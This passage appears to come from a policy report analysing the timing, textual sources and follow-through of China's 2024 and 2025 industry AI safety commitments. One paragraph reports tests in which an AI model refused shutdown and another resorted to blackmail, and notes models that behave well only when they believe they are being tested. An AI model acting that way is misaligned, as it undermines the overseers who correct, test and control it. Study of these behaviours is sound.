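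If the Seoul commitments were the model, a Chinese text should have appeared after May 2024 and probably before the Paris summit, when the Seoul signatories' safety frameworks were due. One appeared 217 days after Seoul and 48 days before Paris. The Seoul model is a weaker explanation for the July 2025 framework, which came more than five months after Paris and almost seven months before the next summit, in New Delhi.

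If the directives only endorsed existing work, the launch dates should have depended on the drafters' progress and the organisers' calendars. Almost any order or delay would fit this view, so the dates can hardly refute it. Supporting it requires evidence that the work came first, and there is some for 2025. CAICT's deadline for the signatories to report how they were carrying out the commitments was 15 March, 41 days before the study session on AI. Concordia AI reports that in July, CAICT and AIIA opened a website summarising 43 common practices from this exercise. Part of what CAICT presented in Shanghai was therefore in preparation before Xi spoke about AI in April.

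The same website showed five new signatories: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms equipment maker ZTE. If all five had signed in May or June, that would give the party-signal view some support, but Concordia AI does not say when they signed.

### How often the leaders speak

Party signals came before the companies' commitments, as the party-signal view predicts. But leaders speak about AI safety so often that some signal precedes almost any date, so this order is weak evidence for the view. As a rough count, the table below lists statements on AI safety or governance by the Central Committee, Xi or another member of the Politburo Standing Committee, from Xi's initiative of October 2023 to his Shanghai speech of July 2026.

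| Date | Statement | Main audience |
|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative | Foreign |
| January 2024 | Li Qiang at Davos | Foreign |
| May 2024 | Joint statement by Xi and President Macron of France | Foreign |
| 4 July 2024 | Li Qiang at the World AI Conference | Foreign and domestic |
| 18 July 2024 | Third Plenum decision | Domestic |
| November 2024 | Xi and Biden on nuclear weapons | Foreign |
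| 21 January 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Foreign |
| 28 February 2025 | Politburo session on public safety | Domestic |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | Domestic |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang at the World AI Conference | Foreign and domestic |
| October 2025 | Central Committee's proposals for the five-year plan | Domestic |
| January 2026 | Politburo session on future technologies | Domestic |
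| July 2026 | Xi at the national science conference | Domestic |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Foreign and domestic |

The list has fourteen statements in 1,003 days, or one about every eleven weeks. Some contain little about safety. Li's speech of 4 July 2024, for example, was largely a call for international cooperation, according to China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024). The list excludes Xi's remarks at the November 2024 G20 summit, which concerned digital governance in general, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing's speech in Paris, because he sits on the Politburo but not its Standing Committee. It probably misses others too, especially after July 2025. Any additions could only raise the share calculated below.

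The plenum decision came 159 days before the December pledge. The calculation uses a 159-day window because a window of exactly five calendar months would miss the pledge by six days. For each of the 1,003 days, it checks whether at least one of the listed statements came in the previous 159 days.

Xi's initiative counts as a recent statement for every day up to 25 March 2024. Li's Davos speech, given before then, extends the coverage into June, and the joint statement with Macron extends it into October. Coverage continues without a gap until the January 2026 session drops out of the window, between 9 June and 9 July 2026 depending on the day of the session. At most 38 days lack a recent statement, so between 96 and 99 percent of days have one.

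One could fairly object that a speech at Davos is not an instruction to Chinese officials. Counting only statements to a domestic audience leaves the plenum decision, the sessions of February and April 2025, the five-year plan proposals and the session of January 2026. The science conference came too late in the period to affect the count. The plenum decision covers 159 days. The two 2025 sessions overlap and together cover 215 days. The proposals and the January session cover 221 to 281 days, again depending on the exact dates. The total is 595 to 655 days, or 59 to 65 percent of the period.

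These shares limit what the order of events can prove. If a directive that causes a pledge always does so within 159 days, and pledges with other causes fall on random days, then finding a directive before a pledge multiplies the odds of the party-signal view by at most 1.04 on the wide count. On the narrow count, the factor is 1.5 to 1.7 for one pledge and 2.3 to 2.8 for both together. So the dates slightly favour the party-signal view, if one ignores foreign speeches.

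Even this is generous to the party-signal explanation, because the window's length was set to include the December pledge. A 92-day window, the gap between the April session and the July framework, would cover only about 40 percent of the days on the narrow count. The July framework's timing would then be stronger evidence of a party signal, but the December pledge would fall outside the window.

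Chinese institutions do not always trace their work to the latest statement. When Xue Lan presented CnAISDA in Paris in February 2025, he said its purpose was to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, according to Tsinghua University. The initiative was then almost sixteen months old, and the plenum decision was seven months old.

### Year-ends, conferences and DeepSeek

Late December is a busy time for MIIT and the bodies under it. Concordia AI records that CAICT published three reports on AI in December 2024. MIIT's new AI standards committee met three days after the pledge, and Jiemian reports that members approved their work priorities for 2025 at that meeting. An institute that answers to a ministry has good reason to finish a project before the year ends, regardless of what the Central Committee said in July.

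Another ordinary explanation could be AIIA's meeting schedule. The alliance, founded in 2017, held its sixteenth plenary in February 2026, so it meets about twice a year. A plenary is a convenient place to announce a joint pledge, but no published account connects the December launch with a plenary.

The 2025 launch date has a simpler explanation, because 26 July was the opening day of the World AI Conference. But this doesn't explain why safety had its own plenary session. Concordia AI notes that none of the conference's main forums or plenaries had focused on safety before. The April study session may have contributed, as may CnAISDA, which organised the plenary as its first major public activity since Paris.

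The smaller sessions are weaker evidence of a party signal. Concordia AI counted 10 forums on AI safety and governance at the 2023 conference, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025. Most of the increase came at the 2024 conference, which opened two weeks before the Central Committee adopted the plenum decision.

The approaching Paris summit is a stronger alternative explanation for the December date. China took the summit seriously enough to send Zhang as Xi's special representative, whereas it had sent a vice-minister to Bletchley. A pledge by seventeen companies would have been useful to his delegation. But if CAICT had been working towards Paris, it would have made sense to collect the companies' reports before the summit, and it set their deadline for 15 March, a month after the summit closed. CAICT may still have thought the list of names was enough.

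The New Delhi summit of February 2026 is a partial test of whether an approaching summit is enough to prompt a revision of the pledge. China and 85 other countries endorsed the summit's declaration, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) reports that the text contained no concrete commitments. CAICT's January 2026 report describes no new revision of the pledge, so an approaching summit was not enough by itself. However, there was less reason to revise the pledge for New Delhi than for Paris, because no deadline from Seoul fell due there.

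DeepSeek's success cannot explain the December pledge, because the model that made the company famous came out in January 2025, about four weeks after the company signed. Earlier progress by Chinese companies might explain it. Singer describes rapid gains by Alibaba, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek over the preceding months, and officials may have begun to think Chinese models were powerful enough to need a pledge.

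DeepSeek matters more for 2025. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the release, according to Singer and colleagues. If the excitement over DeepSeek encouraged both the April session and the July framework, the 92-day gap between them is poor evidence that the session caused the framework.

### Signals without pledges, and pledges without signals

Most of the statements on the list led to no recorded company pledge. Chinese companies did not sign a joint text on AI safety until fourteen months after Xi's initiative of October 2023. The only Chinese signature in between was Zhipu's in Seoul, 216 days after the initiative. The five-year plan proposals of October 2025 and the Politburo session of January 2026 also seem to have led to no pledge, although the record for those months is patchy. Someone who believes in party signals can reasonably reply that companies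 need to write a pledge only once, and that officials answered the later signals with regulation and standards. But then a signal without a pledge no longer counts against the view, which makes it harder to test.

The clearest pledge without a recent signal is AIIA's draft of 31 May 2019. Its wording echoes the leaders' formula, but it came 212 days after the Politburo's first session on AI, outside the 159-day window. A longer window would include it but would also raise the share of days covered by a signal.

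MiniMax and 01.AI joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, 17 days after Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos about disorderly competition over AI. On timing alone, this fits a party signal better than either of the Chinese pledges does. But two American companies joined on the same day, so the approaching Paris summit is a more likely reason.

CAICT also kept working on AI safety when the leadership was quiet about it. In March 2025, while CAICT was collecting the companies' reports, the government's annual work report did not address AI safety, as Concordia AI noted. The official readouts of the November 2025 World Internet Conference, an annual event with close ties to the CAC, also omitted the subject. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* concluded that experts, not top leaders, mainly drove the discussion of frontier risks there. CAICT released a 58-page report on AI safety that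 same month. This doesn't rule out a push from the plenum decision, which was still in force.

### After Xi's speech of July 2026

Xi's speech in Shanghai was a stronger signal than the earlier ones, so it should be the best test of the party-signal view. But Xi addressed his proposals to "all countries" (各国), according to the text in People's Daily (2026), and did not ask companies to promise anything. The Central Committee had not asked them to in 2024 either.

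Governments produced the documents that came out around the speech. On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). On the day of the speech, the National Development and Reform Commission and other departments issued an action plan on international cooperation, which Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes as covering eight areas, including data, computing power and open-source development. The CAC issued an initiative on governing AI agents. Officials must have prepared these documents well before the speech.

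Neither the specialists in DigiChina's collection nor Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up* mentions a new company pledge at the conference. A Chinese industry digest did list a self-discipline pact on AI agents and personal information that month, which may count as one, but the pact deals with privacy and the digest does not link it to Xi. The company announcement that drew the most attention was the release of the Kimi K3 model by Moonshot, which was not among the seventeen companies that signed in December 2024 or the five that joined later.

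It is too early to call this a failed prediction. By 7 October 2026, 82 days had passed since the speech. The 2025 framework came 92 days after the April session, and the same delay would put a new pledge on 17 October. The 2024 delay would put it on 23 December.

A pledge in late December would be weak evidence of a party signal, because it would also fit the year-end habits of MIIT's institutes. Stronger evidence would be companies signing something on a date with no conference or year-end nearby, or a signatory naming the speech as its reason, as Tencent named Xi's call in 2021. If the year ends with no pledge, anyone who holds the party-signal view will have to explain why Xi's most extensive public speech on AI had less effect on companies than one sentence in a 50-page decision.

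## Whose ideas and words are in the pledges?

The wording of the pledges can help identify their sources where the dates cannot, because drafters who work from a document usually leave traces of it in their own text. A clause might come from a party formula, the Seoul commitments, existing Chinese regulation, or what technology companies do anyway. The American promises of 2023 also belong in the comparison, because the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the fuller version published that September, contains the same eight promises as Seoul's list of best practices, in the same order.

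CAICT published CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) in Chinese and English together. The English of its first five clauses differs from that of the China AI Industry Alliance's 2024 version mostly because of the translator's choices. For example, "safety" often became "security and safety", and a user's "database" became a "knowledge base". The 2025 Chinese text is therefore a fair guide to the 2024 Chinese text for those clauses.

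| Passage | Likeliest source | Nearest earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble | Party formulas in CAICT's house style | Xi's 2023 initiative; CAICT's own reports |
| I. Safety team and named leader | Existing Chinese regulation | Cybersecurity Law |
| I. Safeguards for open-source models | CAICT or the companies | No close match |
| II. Red-teaming before release | Foreign pledges | White House |
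| II. Reliability tests in industry, medicine and law | CAICT | No close match |
| III. Protection of training and user data | Existing Chinese regulation | Cybersecurity Law; TC260 |
| IV. Infrastructure security | Chinese regulation and common industry practice | Cybersecurity Law |
| V. Disclosure of abilities and limits | Foreign pledges | Seoul and White House, equally |
| VI. Research on bias and control of agents (2024 only) | Mixed | White House on bias; CAICT on agents |
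| VI. Prevention of misuse (2025 only) | Existing Chinese guidance | TC260 |
| VII. Sharing of best practices (2025 only) | Existing Chinese guidance | TC260 |
| VII. AI literacy and the "intelligence divide" (2025 only) | Party formula | Xi's 2023 initiative; April 2025 readout |

### Party formulas in the preamble

Most of the party language is in the preamble, where the signatories promise that high-level security will safeguard high-quality development (以高水平安全保障高质量发展). The readout of the party's annual economic conference in December 2023 contains the same phrase as a rule for the whole economy. The Third Plenum decision also pairs the two terms at the start of the chapter that contains the sentence on AI.

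When CAICT cited the decision in its December 2024 report on AI risk governance, it used a related phrase, "planning for development and safety together" (统筹发展与安全). A drafter could have taken the formula from the plenum decision, but any official would have known it by then, even without having read the passage on AI.

The promise that AI will be "people-centred" (以人为本) and used "for good" (智能向善) has a clearer history in AI policy. CAICT's report lists people-centred AI among the principles of Xi's 2023 initiative. TC260 put both phrases in the opening lines of its September 2024 framework. Neither phrase is in Xinhua's readout of the April 2025 study session, so that readout was not their source in the July 2025 text.

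The preamble's sentence on risk also goes back to 2023, and it closely matches Xi's initiative in Chinese as well as in translation. The Chinese framework refers to 难以预知的各种风险挑战 (all kinds of unforeseeable risks and challenges). The initiative, as quoted in CAICT's December report, uses nearly the same words but has "complex" before "challenges".

The sentence before it is closer to CAICT's house style. It describes a wave of AI sweeping the globe, with far-reaching effects on the economy, society and human civilisation. Almost the same sentence opens CAICT's *人工智能发展报告* (2024), a survey of AI technology published the same month. The remark about AI releasing "dividends" closely resembles passages in the prefaces to the risk report and to CAICT's January 2026 report. Whoever wrote the preamble was probably used to writing CAICT prefaces.

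Neither pledge uses the leaders' 2018 formula that AI should be safe, reliable and controllable, although AIIA's 2019 draft pact had used it and Xi repeated it three months before the 2025 text. Nor does either pledge mention the oversight system that the plenum called for. The English versions do place the signatories under the "oversight" of all stakeholders, but the Chinese terms differ. The plenum decision uses 监管, regulatory supervision by the state, while the pledges use 监督, which here means scrutiny by society at large.

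The English and Chinese preambles also address different readers. The Chinese preamble describes self-discipline as the key to gaining society's trust (社会信任). The English version refers instead to the trust of "the global community" in 2024 and "the international community" in 2025. The translators evidently expected foreigners to read the pledge, even though the companies were making their promises at home.

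### How much a shared phrase proves

Party phrases are close to compulsory in a document from a state institute. They show that the drafters knew the approved line and wanted to be seen following it, but not why they began the text. A phrase is evidence of a particular source only if the drafters would probably not have used it otherwise, and they would very likely have used "high-quality development" anyway.

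The fourth clause shows that shared vocabulary is not enough to establish borrowing. The companies promised monitoring and emergency response for their AI systems four months before Xi asked officials for both in April 2025. It is far more likely that both used the ordinary language of cybersecurity and disaster planning than that Xi's speechwriters borrowed from an industry alliance.

A promise to do something particular is better evidence, especially if it is unusual, as Seoul's risk thresholds were and red-teaming was not.

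The absence of party wording doesn't rule out party influence either. An official prompted by the plenum decision to commission a pledge might still have left the writing to engineers who copied their checklist from elsewhere. Comparing texts can show what the drafters had read, but not who told them to write a pledge.

### Promises with a foreign model

Four of the eight best practices in AGORA's copy of the Seoul commitments have a clear counterpart in the 2024 Chinese text: red-teaming, public reporting on what a model can do, research on social risks, and the use of AI to address major challenges. Information sharing has a partial counterpart, because the Chinese companies promised to share their research findings with the public.

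The Chinese companies did not promise to protect unreleased model weights, reward outsiders who find flaws, or label AI-generated images and sound. TC260 had proposed rules on labelling in September 2024, so CAICT could leave that subject to regulators. Stressing secrecy about weights would also have been odd for companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish many of theirs.

Where the texts do match, the Chinese wording is often closer to the American commitments than to Seoul's. The Chinese companies promised red-teaming before each release or update, and the American companies tied theirs to "all major public releases" of new models. Seoul's line on red-teaming doesn't specify when it should happen, though another paragraph requires a risk assessment before deployment. In December 2024, CAICT summarised the American promises as strict safety tests before release, which is almost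 the same wording as the second clause of its own text.

The sixth clause of the 2024 pledges resembles the American commitments in two more ways. It includes bias and discrimination among the risks to study, as the White House text does and Seoul's list does not. It also ends with a promise to help with the challenges facing society, just as the American companies promised to help with "society's greatest challenges". The Seoul text refers instead to the world's greatest challenges.

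These differences are small, and a drafter could have mixed both texts or used a summary of either. But they weaken Singer's inference that similar language points to Seoul in particular. The wording supports the broader claim that CAICT borrowed from foreign company pledges, and the Chinese title remains the best sign that the Seoul pledges were among them.

The Chinese companies promised to test for quite different things. Seoul's signatories test for "severe and novel threats", and the American list includes models that help with biological weapons or copy themselves. The Chinese clause focuses on a large model's understanding, reasoning and decisions, and on its reliability in fields such as health care and law. CAICT kept the foreign method but applied it to the problems of selling AI to Chinese businesses. The foreign texts also require outside testers or independent experts, whereas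 the Chinese clause mentions only a professional testing team.

The transparency clause is the closest match to the foreign texts. The companies promise to disclose a model's functions, suitable fields of use and limitations (功能、适用领域以及局限性). The Seoul and White House texts list capabilities, limitations, and domains of appropriate and inappropriate use, so the Chinese clause omits only the inappropriate uses. A domestic body, TC260, had already recommended disclosing the principles, capacities, application scenarios and safety risks of AI products. But the foreign texts are still the likelier source, because "limitations" is the one element of the Chinese clause missing from TC260's list.

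Of the three promises that most resemble Seoul's, the one to name a person responsible for safety has the strongest claim to a Chinese origin. It resembles Seoul's promise to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources", but the Chinese text is more specific and says each company must designate a person in charge of safety (安全负责人). China's Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, already required network operators to designate a person in charge of network security (网络安全负责人). In its December report, CAICT also advised companies to set up a risk team under a core person in charge, with smaller groups for legal compliance and technical security.

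### Clauses that CAICT could write from Chinese sources

The clauses on data and infrastructure draw little from the foreign pledges. The Cybersecurity Law already required operators to monitor their networks, encrypt important data and prepare emergency plans. TC260's 2024 guidance added dangers specific to AI, including poisoned training data and attacks on computing infrastructure. The companies were largely promising to do for AI what the law and technical guidance already called for.

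CAICT's report covers the same topics in more detail, including what red and blue teams should test. It also suggests that companies manage risks by identifying them, assessing them and then responding, and the pledge's first clause likewise commits companies to define how they will identify and respond to risks. CAICT published the report in the same month as the pledge, so it may show what the drafters were thinking better than any leader's statement does.

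The most distinctive promise in the text, found in the first clause, is to take suitable safety measures when releasing a model as open source. Neither foreign text has an equivalent. Singer notes that companies like DeepSeek are especially competitive in open-source models. CAICT's report gives another reason for the promise, which is that flaws in open models spread quickly across borders, so the industry has to do more itself. It mentions security holes that researchers found in several open-source AI projects in October 2024.

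The promise is also vague, since the companies can decide what counts as suitable. But CAICT would not have found it in the plenum's sentence on AI or in the Seoul commitments, so it probably came from CAICT's own work or from the companies, several of which had open models to protect from criticism.

### What changed in July 2025

When CAICT revised the text, it barely changed the first five clauses, rewrote the sixth and added a seventh. The new clause contains the best textual evidence for the party-signal view.

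In the seventh clause, companies promise to join international exchanges on AI safety, share experience of managing risks, promote public understanding of science and provide training. These efforts are meant to improve AI literacy and help close the "intelligence divide" (智能鸿沟), the gap between those who benefit from AI and those who do not. According to Xinhua, Xi had called in April for AI literacy education for all of society, broad international cooperation and a Chinese contribution to closing the global divide. None of these subjects was in the December text.

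Most of the vocabulary is older than the April session, however. The Chinese text of the 2023 initiative already called for closing the intelligence divide. TC260 warned in its September 2024 framework that AI could widen the divide between regions, and recommended international cooperation "with the best practices shared worldwide". In December 2024 CAICT urged companies to share good practice and take part in unofficial international dialogues.

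"AI literacy" is the most likely April borrowing, though it too had precedents. The government had been promoting "digital literacy and skills" since 2021, and the framework's phrase, "AI literacy and skill levels" (人工智能素养和技能水平), looks like an update of it. The White House text had also committed companies to support educating and training students and workers and to help citizens understand AI.

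CAICT also had a simpler reason to add the clause when it did. The framework came out under the name of CnAISDA, which dealt mainly with foreigners, at a meeting where, by CAICT's account, experts discussed how to narrow the intelligence divide. CnAISDA would have wanted a clause on international cooperation even if the Politburo had not discussed AI in April. Xi's remarks may have influenced the wording and made it easier to include companies' social responsibilities, but the clause uses none of his more distinctive language, such as AI as an "international public good", and does not mention the Global South.

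CAICT's clearer borrowing from April is the phrase "beneficial, safe and fair", but that phrase appears in its announcement, not in the framework, so it isn't evidence of where the clauses came from.

The changes to the sixth clause are harder to reconcile with the party-signal view. In December 2024 the companies promised to assess bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in new applications such as AI agents and robots. In the July text, which omits these examples, they promise to assess how AI might be misused in frontier fields and to prevent its misuse in "high-risk scenarios" (高危场景).

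Xi's April remarks, as reported, mention controllability but not misuse. Three months later, CAICT removed the text's reference to uncontrollable agents, which a drafter revising the text to match the readout would have kept and perhaps expanded. When CAICT announced the revision, it mentioned the new material on frontier risks but not what it had removed.

TC260 is the more likely source of the new wording. Its 2024 framework recommended tracing how customers use AI systems, to keep the systems out of high-risk applications such as making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. CAICT's December report also warned that people might misuse AI to obtain such weapons. The July clause names no weapons, so readers have to know these documents to guess what "high-risk scenarios" includes.

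CAICT was still worried about control six months later. Its January 2026 report describes a test in which OpenAI's o3 model refused to shut down in 7 out of 100 runs, and another in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84 percent of runs. It also recommends ways to catch a model that behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it.

CAICT has published no explanation for the deletion. It may have been ordinary editing, since the general promise of frontier safety research still covers agents. Companies may also have been uncomfortable with the old text, because an uncontrollable agent is a defect in the product rather than misuse by a customer, and many signatories were selling agents by 2025.

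The July 2026 pact on AI agents and personal data did not address the issue either. The China Internet Association released it, with Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcengine and 27 others among the first signatories, according to TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026).

### No thresholds and no promise to stop

Neither Chinese text contains a risk threshold or a promise to halt work on a dangerous model. The closest equivalent is the "risk baseline" in the first clause. The English version describes it as "realistic", but the Chinese (符合实际需求) is closer to "suited to actual needs". A baseline is usually a minimum standard that a product must meet, so a company that meets it can continue its work. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had to act if they crossed a threshold, and they agreed that it should be possible to tell whether they had. The Chinese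 companies do not have to publish their baselines or say what happens if a model fails to meet them.

CAICT, a state institute, knew what Seoul's signatories had promised and did not object in principle to stopping. In its December report, it advised companies to postpone or cancel the deployment of an AI system if a high-priority risk would do serious harm in a particular application and they could not reduce it soon. This advice concerned deployment and came with a comparison of costs and benefits, whereas Seoul's signatories promised not to develop the model at all in the extreme case.

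Singer attributes the pledge's lack of red lines to growth policy, since they could have looked like overregulation. The rest of the pledge fits this explanation, because it mostly commits companies to things they were already doing or had to do by law.

But growth policy does not fully explain the gap. The Seoul commitments let companies choose their own thresholds, so a company could have set them so high that they would not restrict it for years. Zhipu accepted the commitments in May 2024 without any obvious trouble from Beijing. In September 2024, TC260, a state committee working under the same growth policy, proposed that systems above a certain threshold of computing and reasoning capacity should be registered and meet safety requirements throughout their life cycle.

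TC260's proposal suggests another reason. Under it, the authorities use a threshold to decide which systems to supervise, and companies do not get to choose. An official who saw thresholds this way would have had little reason to put them in a voluntary pledge, and might have thought it improper for companies to decide which risks to the public were intolerable. This view would fit China's general pattern of state licensing, but no published source shows that anyone involved in the pledge made this argument.

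A more mundane possible reason is the mix of signatories. An alliance seeking seventeen signatures would have preferred promises that a telecoms operator could keep as easily as DeepSeek could. That explains the 2024 text quite well, but not the 2025 one, which CAICT promoted as a response to frontier risks.

By July 2025, the idea of thresholds was hard to overlook. The English version of CnAISDA's Paris document had called for early-warning thresholds that February. Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, who both attended the framework's launch in July, signed a statement in Shanghai that month calling for red lines on AI behaviour, according to CAICT's January 2026 report. The framework has neither thresholds nor red lines. Companies probably did not sign it separately, so the need to win seventeen signatures does not explain the omission well this time. But CAICT did need the existing signatories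 to put the framework into practice, and some of them might have dropped out if the text had been stricter.

Some of the reluctance may have been technical. In January 2026 CAICT wrote that the probability of events such as the use of AI in biological or chemical weapons was hard to calculate, and that companies struggled to turn abstract demands for risk assessment into practice. Developers elsewhere had the same problem and published thresholds anyway, often based on what a model can do rather than on the probability of a disaster. Uncertainty about measurement is a better reason for setting modest thresholds than for setting none.

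Growth policy probably explains why nobody in authority insisted on thresholds. The state's habit of setting limits itself better explains why CAICT could leave them out of a company pledge without seeming careless about safety.

CAICT's advice has since moved a little closer to the Seoul commitments. The January 2026 report tells developers to set criteria for how much frontier risk they will accept, and cites OpenAI's practice of deploying only models rated at medium risk or below. But it describes the Seoul signatories as promising only to develop AI responsibly and complete specified tests before release. It leaves out the thresholds and the promise to halt, both of which CAICT had described thirteen months earlier.

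## What companies and regulators did after the directives

The Central Committee asked for state oversight of AI in July 2024, so regulators had more reason to respond than companies did. Over the next fifteen months, Chinese agencies published a risk framework and its revision, an emergency guide, a new national emergency plan and an amended Cybersecurity Law. Some of this work repeats the leaders' statements, but agencies had drafted part of it before the matching statement came out and credited another part to an older statement.

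### Frameworks, plans and a law

TC260 published its governance framework 53 days after the plenum decision, and China Media Project took it as a first look at the oversight system the party had promised. But when the CAC announced a third version in September 2026, it said TC260 had issued the first two to implement Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. The CAC's notice, reprinted in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), does not mention the plenum. TC260 may have preferred the initiative because foreigners know it better, but if it had seen its work as a response to the Central Committee, it would probably have mentioned the decision somewhere.

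The framework is not binding. China Media Project called it a roadmap, or even a wishlist, and expected the CAC to settle the details in later notices. The CAC, MIIT's rival, had already tried a softer approach in late August 2024, with a "self-discipline initiative" to raise the industry's awareness of data security, model compliance and ethics. This came about six weeks after the plenum and four months before AIIA made its own appeal to companies. The timing fits the idea that agencies compete to fill in the details of a directive, although China Media Project does not tie the initiative to the plenum's decision.

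TC260 and the national computer emergency team revised the framework in September 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, the new version made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. Xi is first known to have used that term about AI ten months later. The revision also added derived risks, such as harm to employment and ethics, to the framework, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a Korean commentary. Xi's "secondary" risks (衍生风险) can equally be translated as "derived". So two terms that specialists noticed in his Shanghai speech had precedents in TC260's work, and his speechwriters may have taken them from there.

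TC260 likewise circulated a draft of its emergency guide for generative AI in December 2024 and issued the final text in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents, which range from AI-generated cyberattacks to hidden backdoors in models, into ten categories and four levels of severity. It advises providers to monitor model inputs and outputs automatically in real time. Its advice covers four stages: preparation, early warning, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues trace the stages to China's Emergency Response Law and the categories to an existing national standard, so little of the guide's structure comes from leaders' statements.

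The draft also came four months before Xi asked the Politburo for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. These measures resemble the middle two stages of the law, so TC260's engineers and Xi's drafters could both have drawn on it.

The plenum's influence is easier to see in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which lists AI security with earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention". Seven months earlier, the plenum decision had similarly grouped AI with disaster relief, biosafety and cybersecurity. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI. They may be right, but including AI in a list is weak evidence of what worried the planners.

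After the April 2025 study session, the State Council published a national security white paper that promised "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response" for technologies such as AI, wording taken almost verbatim from Xi's 2023 initiative. The amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that October has the most direct link to a recent directive. The legislature's spokesman had explained it in the April readout's terms. The amendment adds language on AI risk monitoring, assessment and security oversight but creates no new binding duties for developers.

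The more demanding rules came from earlier regulatory work. A national standard of April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk in generative AI services and sets quantitative thresholds for testing them. Because it implements the CAC's 2023 measures on chatbots, most of the risks concern content, discrimination, commercial fairness and individual rights. Zhang and colleagues note that Chinese rules still mainly target harms of this sort. They think the standard nevertheless shows that regulators are willing to set numerical thresholds for safety, which no Chinese company has done in its pledges.

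### What the signatories disclosed

CAICT followed up on the 2024 commitments with one round of disclosure, a July 2025 summary of 43 practices common to the companies that reported. Many voluntary pledges lead to less. The summary describes how companies organise their safety work, but it would be of little help to a customer choosing between two models.

Chinese developers publish few safety results for individual models. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and 15 September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It could match a published safety result to only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent. For nine models, about 1 percent, the developer had published the result by launch. The researchers found no safety disclosure for 813 models, but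 added that companies could have run tests in private.

Seven of the nine developers, all but Moonshot and StepFun, signed the 2024 commitments. They promised to red-team each model before release and to describe its abilities, limits and risks to the public. They did not promise to publish test results, so a company could comply with the red-teaming clause and still appear among SemiAnalysis's 813 blanks. It is harder to reconcile that many blanks with the transparency clause. But SemiAnalysis's count starts four years before the pledge, and counting only models released since December 2024 would be a fairer test of whether signing changed anything.

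Some companies may do more safety testing than they disclose. Zhang and colleagues write that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, but did not disclose the evaluations. Both are frontier risks, and the CAC's registration questions deal mainly with other matters. Either the company chose to run the tests or someone outside asked for them. A directive might have prompted such a request, but this can't be checked because the evaluations are unpublished.

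For a November 2025 report, the think tank CAICT tested fifteen code-writing models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two as high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. All three developers had signed the pledge that CAICT drafted, so the tests were in effect a check on signatories, though they covered only one hazard.

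*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), a collection of impressions from the Shanghai conference that July, reports that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. Developers told Alvin Wang Graylin that they follow government rules and already find them burdensome. Several argued that American chip controls leave labs short of computing power and so more likely to cut corners on testing. The effect is plausible, though developers have an obvious interest in claiming it. Graylin found loss of control largely absent from the labs' priorities, a year and a half after seventeen companies had promised to research frontier risks.

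Companies don't always follow binding rules either, which makes weak follow-through on a voluntary pledge less surprising. The CAC's rules of November 2022 require watermarks on AI-generated video. China Media Project found in 2024 that companies followed the rules unevenly and that some video services removed the watermark for paying customers, while the authorities seemed to tolerate this.

### Thresholds in Shanghai and abroad

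Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments, had made a more specific promise to publish a safety framework with risk thresholds. In 2025 AI Frontiers reported that none of them had fulfilled their commitments and that compliance among other signatories was patchy.

The developer that did publish such a framework was Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute that had signed neither the Seoul nor the Chinese pledge. It released its Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with Concordia AI in July 2025, around the time of the conference where CAICT launched the revised commitments. The framework's "yellow lines" are early warnings that call for more protection and oversight, while its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk and can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line for biology is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful agents,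 and the laboratory proposes specific benchmarks to test for this. It also suggests predicting a model's abilities before training begins.

The laboratory and Concordia AI then applied the framework to a range of Chinese and foreign models and published the results. AI Frontiers considered this a significant step because Chinese researchers had previously paid little attention to risks such as strategic deception. The evaluators used testing software from Britain's AI Security Institute.

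This suggests that the 2025 commitments lack thresholds more because of a choice about what to ask of companies than because the idea was banned. A state-backed laboratory was able to publish red lines in the same month, and it belongs to CnAISDA, which hosted the launch of the commitments. But the laboratory cannot impose its red lines on anyone else. Triolo sees little public evidence that it has legal authority to demand early access to models from Alibaba, Tencent or DeepSeek, or that its findings affect regulatory approval. It also builds its own models, which makes it an awkward judge of other developers' models.

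American companies also still rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's AI business, together with OpenAI's president, signed an accord at the White House on controlling frontier models. They promised internal controls, teams to maintain them, independent outside assessors and supervision by a board committee. A China National Radio report (2026) noted that the accord lists no penalties. But the accord goes further than the Chinese commitments by requiring outside assessors.

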